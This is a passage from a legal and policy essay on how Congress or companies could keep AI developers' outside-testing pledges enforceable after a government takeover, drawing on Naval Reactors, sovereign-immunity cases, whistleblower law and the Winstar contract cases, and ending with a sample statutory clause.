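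A government can also regulate a private company and leave it to take the blame for an unpopular policy, as Teodoro, Zhang and Switzer argue in *Private Implementation of Public Policy*. It could likewise make a private AI developer wait for outside tests and let the company explain the delay. If the government owned the laboratory, the president would have to explain why a rival country had released its model first.

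Few of the public bodies in the pollution study resemble a federal AI laboratory. Only 15 of the 346 public power plants and 73 of the 3,797 public water utilities were federal, and local governments owned most of the rest. The plants and utilities also had an outside regulator that set standards and inspected them, which no federal agency yet does for advanced AI. The study is therefore weak evidence about how carefully a federal laboratory would test its models. It is better evidence that officials would hesitate to punish the laboratory, because that reluctance comes from public ownership rather than anything specific to water or air.

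Konisky and Teodoro themselves warned against treating privatisation as the simple answer, according to Newswise, which distributes universities' press releases.

### Naval Reactors

Some public programmes have excellent safety records. Naval Reactors, a joint office of the US Navy and the Department of Energy, has designed and overseen the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers since the late 1940s. The government counts more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. In 1991 GAO, which had repeatedly criticised the Energy Department's other nuclear sites, reviewed the programme's laboratories and training sites and found no significant deficiencies.

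Public ownership alone does not explain this record. In January 1961 an Army reactor in Idaho exploded and killed its three operators after one of them pulled a control rod too far out. The reactor's design allowed a single rod to start a runaway reaction. The Energy Department's nuclear weapons plants polluted their surroundings so badly that the FBI raided one of them, Rocky Flats in Colorado, in 1989.

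Naval Reactors differs mainly in how the government runs it. Its founder, Admiral Hyman Rickover, led it for more than 30 years and personally interviewed the officers who would operate his reactors. One office is responsible for each reactor from design to disposal, so nobody can pass a problem to another department. The director now has an eight-year term, as long as two presidential terms, under an order that Reagan signed in 1982 and Congress later wrote into law. In the early 1950s, the Navy passed Rickover over for promotion, which would have forced him to retire, but senators pressed it to reconsider and he became an admiral.

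Most of the public checks played little part. Naval Reactors does much of its work in secret and does not need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian power stations. Outsiders could not have sued it for skipping a test. Its record is therefore evidence that a government laboratory can be careful, but it is little evidence that lawsuits and public scrutiny would make one careful.

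An AI laboratory could copy some of this, such as a long-serving director with authority over every release. The technical conditions would be harder to copy, because Naval Reactors uses a few designs for decades and understands the physics well, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months and often cannot explain why a model behaves as it does. The Navy also has a strong reason of its own to avoid accidents, since a failed reactor could kill its sailors and foreign ports might stop admitting its ships. An untested AI model would mostly harm people outside the organization that released it.

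## How to keep pledges enforceable after a takeover

Congress could pass a law restoring most of the pressures that a takeover would weaken. The law would have to make the pledge a legal duty, say who may sue, waive sovereign immunity, protect staff who report violations, require public reports, and give one body the power to stop a release. It should cover every developer of the most capable models, whether publicly or privately owned. The best time to pass it is before any takeover, because one as quick as that of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would leave little time to debate the wording.

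### Writing the duty

Congress could write the promise into statute by banning the release of any model that outsiders have not tested. It could instead order laboratories to follow whatever framework they publish, as California's SB 53 does, or tell an agency to write a regulation. These two options adapt more easily as testing methods change, but they let officials or the laboratory loosen the duty later. A sensible compromise is to require outside testing in the statute and leave the methods to regulation.

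Drafters often make pledges unenforceable by using vague words. Under *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance*, a duty to test "adequately" would be too broad for a judge to enforce.

A pledge also needs to define "release". US law has long barred the Pentagon from putting a major weapon into full production before operational testing is complete, but it allows limited production before then. The Pentagon did not approve the F-35 fighter for full production until March 2024, after the manufacturer had delivered more than 990. An AI laboratory could use a similar exception by calling an untested model a "preview" and giving it to millions of people.

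### Choosing who may sue

Congress can authorise federal agencies, states, injured people or all of them to sue. The EPA's *Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA) and Federal Facilities*, a guide to how the main hazardous-waste law applies to government sites, lists enforcement by the EPA, states, tribes and citizens. An AI statute needs a similar range of enforcers. If only the FTC could sue, the president could block a case by dismissing the commissioners, which *Trump v. Slaughter* allows.

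Congress cannot give everyone the right to sue, because the Constitution requires plaintiffs to show a concrete injury of their own, a requirement called standing. States face this limit too. In *Massachusetts v. Mellon* (1923) the Supreme Court held that a state cannot sue the federal government on its residents' behalf, but in 2007 it let Massachusetts sue over the loss of the state's own coastline. A state attorney general would therefore have a stronger claim to standing if state hospitals had bought the untested model.

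Congress can help keep pledges enforceable by giving the public a right to specific information. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), voters wanted a lobbying group to disclose its donors and spending, as they believed election law required. The Supreme Court held that being refused that information was enough of an injury to let them sue. If a statute required a public certificate of outside testing, someone who needed the certificate to choose a model could sue if the laboratory didn't publish it. Judges have since become stricter about how the missing information must affect the plaintiff.

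### Waiving immunity

Courts read waivers of government immunity narrowly, so a gap in the wording nearly always helps the government. The US Merchant Marine Academy, a federal college, dismissed first-year student James Lane after a doctor diagnosed him with diabetes. Congress had banned disability discrimination in programmes that federal agencies run. A judge ordered the academy to take Lane back, and the government accepted that order but refused to pay damages.

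In *Lane v. Peña* (1996) the Supreme Court sided with the government because the section on remedies mentioned agencies that fund other people's programmes, but not agencies that run their own. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote for the majority that a waiver of immunity must be "unequivocally expressed in statutory text", so speeches and committee reports are not enough. Each remedy also needs its own waiver, which is why Lane got his place back but received no damages.

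The Court applied the same rule to the size of a payment in *Federal Aviation Administration v. Cooper* (2012). Stanmore Cooper, a private pilot, had hidden his HIV diagnosis from the aviation agency but disclosed it to claim disability benefits. The agencies compared their records and discovered this. He sued under the Privacy Act, which makes the government pay "actual damages" for intentional violations, and claimed only for humiliation and distress. He lost 5–3 because "actual damages" could plausibly mean financial loss alone. If an untested federal chatbot leaked its users' medical questions, most of those users would suffer humiliation and distress, as Cooper did, rather than financial loss.

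Congress does not need set wording to waive the government's immunity from suit. In *Department of Agriculture Rural Development Rural Housing Service v. Kirtz* (2024), Reginald Kirtz said he had repaid a federal housing loan, yet the Agriculture Department kept telling a credit agency that he was behind. The justices unanimously let him sue because the credit-reporting statute allows suits against "any person" who breaks it and defines "person" to include government agencies. Congress can therefore either state that it waives immunity or create a right to sue that explicitly covers government bodies, and a careful drafter would do both.

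#### Fines for past violations

In 1986 Ohio sued the Energy Department over pollution from its uranium plant at Fernald. The department agreed that it needed permits like any other polluter and that courts could fine it for disobeying their orders. It denied that it owed fines for past violations.

The Supreme Court agreed with the department in *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), which FindLaw reproduces. The water-pollution statute made federal sites subject to "sanctions", which could be read to cover only fines for disobeying an order. The hazardous-waste statute listed permits, reports and injunctions but did not mention fines for past conduct. The water statute also referred to "civil penalties arising under Federal law", and the justices could not work out why. Justice David Souter suggested, "Perhaps someone was careless," and resolved the doubt in the government's favour.

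This distinction would be crucial in the test case because the untested release and the false statement would both have happened before anyone sued. A judge who could fine the laboratory only for disobeying a court order could not punish it for either one, though the threat of a fine could deter another breach.

Congress responded within six months with the Federal Facility Compliance Act of 1992, which expressly waived federal sites' immunity from hazardous-waste fines, "regardless of whether such penalties or fines are punitive or coercive in nature". But for three years the Energy Department could not be fined for storing waste that was both hazardous and radioactive, provided that it managed the waste properly. According to the notes in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, it has kept that protection since then as long as it complies with an approved plan and an order to follow that plan.

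Congress also changed only the waste law. In August 1992 an appeals court refused to impose penalties on the Interior Department for violating a water-pollution permit at the Leadville Tunnel in Colorado, according to ELR's summary of *Sierra Club v. Lujan* (1992). The October Act did not authorize such penalties. Appeals courts later disagreed about whether states could fine federal sites for past air pollution. An AI waiver would therefore have to name every law it was meant to cover, including state consumer-protection and AI laws.

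#### Claims that do not reach the government

Flamingo Industries made mail sacks for the Postal Service until the Service ended its contract. The company sued, alleging that the Service was trying to create a monopoly. Congress had allowed the Postal Service to be sued, but in *Postal Service v. Flamingo* (2004) the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Antitrust law applies to a "person", and the Court held that the Postal Service was part of the United States, which cannot be sued as a "person" under that law.

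In December 2006, Congress changed the law so that the Postal Service counts as a person under the FTC Act's ban on deceptive practices and under federal trademark law (39 U.S.C. § 409). It must also obey antitrust law for products outside its legal monopoly. Justice Department lawyers may not defend it in these suits, so it has to hire its own. It also pays any judgment from its own funds.

Section 409 is the closest existing model for the test case. If Congress copied it for a federal AI corporation, the FTC could accuse the corporation of deceiving the public about outside testing. Customers would gain little, because they cannot sue under the FTC Act. Section 409 also keeps the Postal Service under the Federal Tort Claims Act. If the corporation were treated the same way, that act's exclusion for misrepresentation would still block most claims for damages over false statements about testing.

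### Protecting staff who report

Congress could extend the Whistleblower Protection Act to a new AI corporation or write a separate law for AI staff. A separate law would be better, because the Act sends employees to a board whose members the president can dismiss. The new law could let AI staff take unresolved complaints to a federal jury, as most contractors' staff already can.

When whistleblower protections fail, it is usually because they cover only some reports or some employees. The law should cover evaluators and contractors as well as staff, and it should protect reports about a missing test even when nobody can yet show that the model is dangerous. It should bar the president from exempting the laboratory by calling it an intelligence unit. It should also allow classified reports to the congressional committees and to GAO, Congress's auditor, whose employees can hold clearances.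 After *Lane*, the law would have to explicitly provide for damages if Congress wanted a researcher to receive them.

### Publishing reports with a classified annex

A public report should say whether outsiders tested the model, who they were, when they did it, and whether they objected to the release. Details that would help an attacker could go in a classified annex for Congress and GAO.

Officials have an incentive to move everything embarrassing into the annex. Congress can limit this by listing the facts that must appear in public. It did something similar for surveillance in 2015, when it required intelligence officials to publish yearly counts of certain court orders and estimates of how many people the orders targeted, though the targets' names stay secret.

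Reporting duties can also lapse with few people noticing. The hazardous-waste law required the president to report to Congress every January on the federal sites he had exempted from it. That duty ended in May 2000 under a general law that cancelled many regular reports. A report that the laboratory must publish before each release would be harder to drop unnoticed than an annual one, because releasing without it would be illegal.

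### Giving one body the power to stop a release

Congress could give this power to a regulator, a court, or an official inside the laboratory. GAO would be the hardest government body for a president to influence, but *Bowsher v. Synar* prevents it from carrying out the law. Private testers would be more independent, but courts are wary of laws that give government power to private groups.

The law should require the regulator to certify each model before release. If the regulator could only object, it could let a dangerous model through by doing nothing, because it was afraid or short of staff. The Pentagon's weapons testing office, for example, has lost much of its staff. Major weapons cannot go into full production until its director has reported on their tests, but in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half. If AI releases required a certificate, such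 cuts would delay them, although the president could still appoint someone who signed everything.

Congress would probably insist on an exemption for emergencies. The hazardous-waste law lets the president exempt a federal site for up to a year at a time if the "paramount interest of the United States" requires it. A lack of money counts as a reason only if the president has asked Congress for the money and Congress has refused.

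The one-year limit has not prevented long exemptions. In 1994 workers from Area 51, the secret Air Force base in Nevada, sued, alleging that the base had burned toxic waste in open pits. The next year President Bill Clinton exempted the base from any waste rule that would reveal classified information, and he and his successors kept renewing the exemption. An AI law could require Congress to approve any renewal.

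### A sample clause

The following clause would cover the test case. The Release Examiner is an invented official, and staff protection would need its own section.

Congress could keep safety-testing pledges enforceable after a takeover by passing a law that binds anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including federal departments, agencies and corporations, conservators, and contractors acting for any of them. The law would bar these developers from releasing a model, even as a preview, until an independent evaluator has tested it and the Release Examiner has published a certificate that names the evaluator and gives the dates of the tests. It would also bar them from making false or misleading public statements about that testing. A State, or any person harmed by a violation, could sue in federal district court, which could issue injunctions, award damages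 for financial loss and emotional distress, and impose civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, whether past or continuing. The law would waive the United States' sovereign immunity from these suits and from each of these remedies, and sections 2679 and 2680 of title 28 would not limit them.

The two sections of title 28 named in (d) contain the Federal Tort Claims Act's exclusions for misrepresentation and policy judgements. A court would probably not apply them to a new federal claim, but the drafter should not leave the question open.

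The table checks the clause against the four questions that define a lever.

| Question | Answer | What a laboratory would argue |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it? | States and anyone harmed | The plaintiff has no injury of its own |
| On what basis? | Two statutory duties, even if the laboratory has withdrawn its pledge | The evaluator was "independent" enough |
| Against whom? | The laboratory, whether public or private | Using a model inside the military is not a "release" |
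| With what consequence? | Injunctions, damages and, in the test case, up to $2 million in penalties | An injunction would endanger national security |

The certificate would make the case much easier to prove. The government could invoke the state secrets privilege to keep a test report out of court, but a plaintiff would need to show only that the Examiner had published no certificate. The clause is weakest against secret military use. Congress could extend (a) to models that an agency uses without releasing them and put the certificate in the classified annex, but hardly anyone outside government would then know enough to sue.

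### Who pays the fine

Fining a federal laboratory moves public money from one account to another, and if a state wins the fine, federal taxpayers pay it. Under the 1992 Act, states must generally spend hazardous-waste fines on environmental projects, and an AI law could similarly require that penalties fund independent testing. Fines would deter managers more if they came out of the laboratory's own budget, as they do at the Postal Service.

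Congress could also make individual officials criminally liable. The hazardous-waste law shields federal employees from civil fines for their official work but not from prosecution. In 1989 a jury convicted three civilian Army engineers at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland of hazardous-waste crimes, and they received probation and community service. An official who knowingly lied about a safety test might fear a criminal record more than a fine on the laboratory. But the federal prosecutors who would bring the case work for the president, who could also pardon the official.

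Congress could remove all these consequences by repealing the clause, or suspend them for a year in a spending bill. It could also exempt a single laboratory, as it exempted the Tellico Dam.

### What a company can do before a takeover

The government may still owe damages for breaking a contract even if the law has changed since it signed. The Tucker Act of 1887 lets people sue the United States for breach of contract, and the Court of Federal Claims hears the larger cases. The court usually awards money rather than ordering the government to keep its promise. A pledge to the public is not a contract, so the company would have to include the pledge in an agreement with the government, such as the one for the sale of its shares.

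The main precedent comes from the savings-bank crisis of the 1980s. The federal deposit insurer could not afford to close all the failing banks, so regulators encouraged healthier banks to take them over by letting the buyers count an accounting asset called supervisory goodwill towards their required capital. In 1989 Congress largely ended that practice, and regulators seized two of the three banks that later sued.

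In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), seven of the nine justices held that the government owed the banks damages. They agreed that Congress had been free to change the law, but disagreed about why the government's two main defences failed.

One defence was that the government gives up its power to regulate only if it says so in unmistakable terms. Four justices replied that the regulators had kept this power and only agreed to bear the cost if the law changed. Three others thought the promise was unmistakable.

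The other defence was the sovereign acts doctrine, which protects the government as a contractor from the effects of its own general laws. In one case, a Mr Horowitz bought silk from the Army after the First World War, and the price fell while a government embargo on shipping silk by rail delayed delivery. The Court refused him damages in 1925 because the embargo applied to everyone. In *Winstar*, three justices thought the doctrine could not excuse a law that had the substantial effect of releasing the government from its own unfavourable contracts. Chief Justice William Rehnquist complained in dissent that the ruling reduced the doctrine to a "shell", according to the Federalist Society's *United States v. Winstar*.

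*Winstar* has also helped plaintiffs when Congress changed tax law. According to Judge Pauline Newman's opinion in *First Nationwide Bank v. United States* (2005), the Court of Federal Claims awarded a bank damages because a 1993 tax amendment had broken the government's contract with it.

An AI company could apply this lesson when negotiating with a government that is buying a stake and promising not to use its votes to end outside testing. The agreement should say that the government will pay a stated sum if it breaks the promise, even if a later law requires the breach. Stating the sum in advance matters because nobody could easily prove how much money a missing test had cost them. The sum should be a reasonable estimate of the loss, since courts refuse to enforce penalties in contracts, and it should have a limit, because federal law generally forbids officials to make open-ended promises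 to pay.

Someone outside the company should also have the right to enforce the promise, because a government that owned the whole company would be unlikely to sue itself. The OpenAI Foundation could hold that right, because buying OpenAI's business would not by itself give the government control of the charity. A university that tests models could also hold it.

Companies can also write terms into their private contracts that apply when a company changes owners. These terms could let testers keep the right to publish past results, let staff keep their unvested shares if they resigned because the new owner had dropped the pledge, and let a hospital cancel its subscription for a refund. If a federal agency took over the hospital's contract and then skipped the promised tests, the hospital could also sue for breach under the Tucker Act, and the exclusion for misrepresentation would not bar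 that claim.

A broken pledge should trigger these terms, because a takeover law could cancel terms triggered only by the takeover. The 2008 mortgage law, for example, lets a conservator enforce most contracts even if they say they end when a conservator takes charge. A term that applied whenever any owner skipped a promised test would be harder to override.

Even a good contract would be slow to enforce. Glendale Federal, one of the three banks in *Winstar*, won about $381 million, and an appeals court upheld the award in 2004, 15 years after Congress changed the law.
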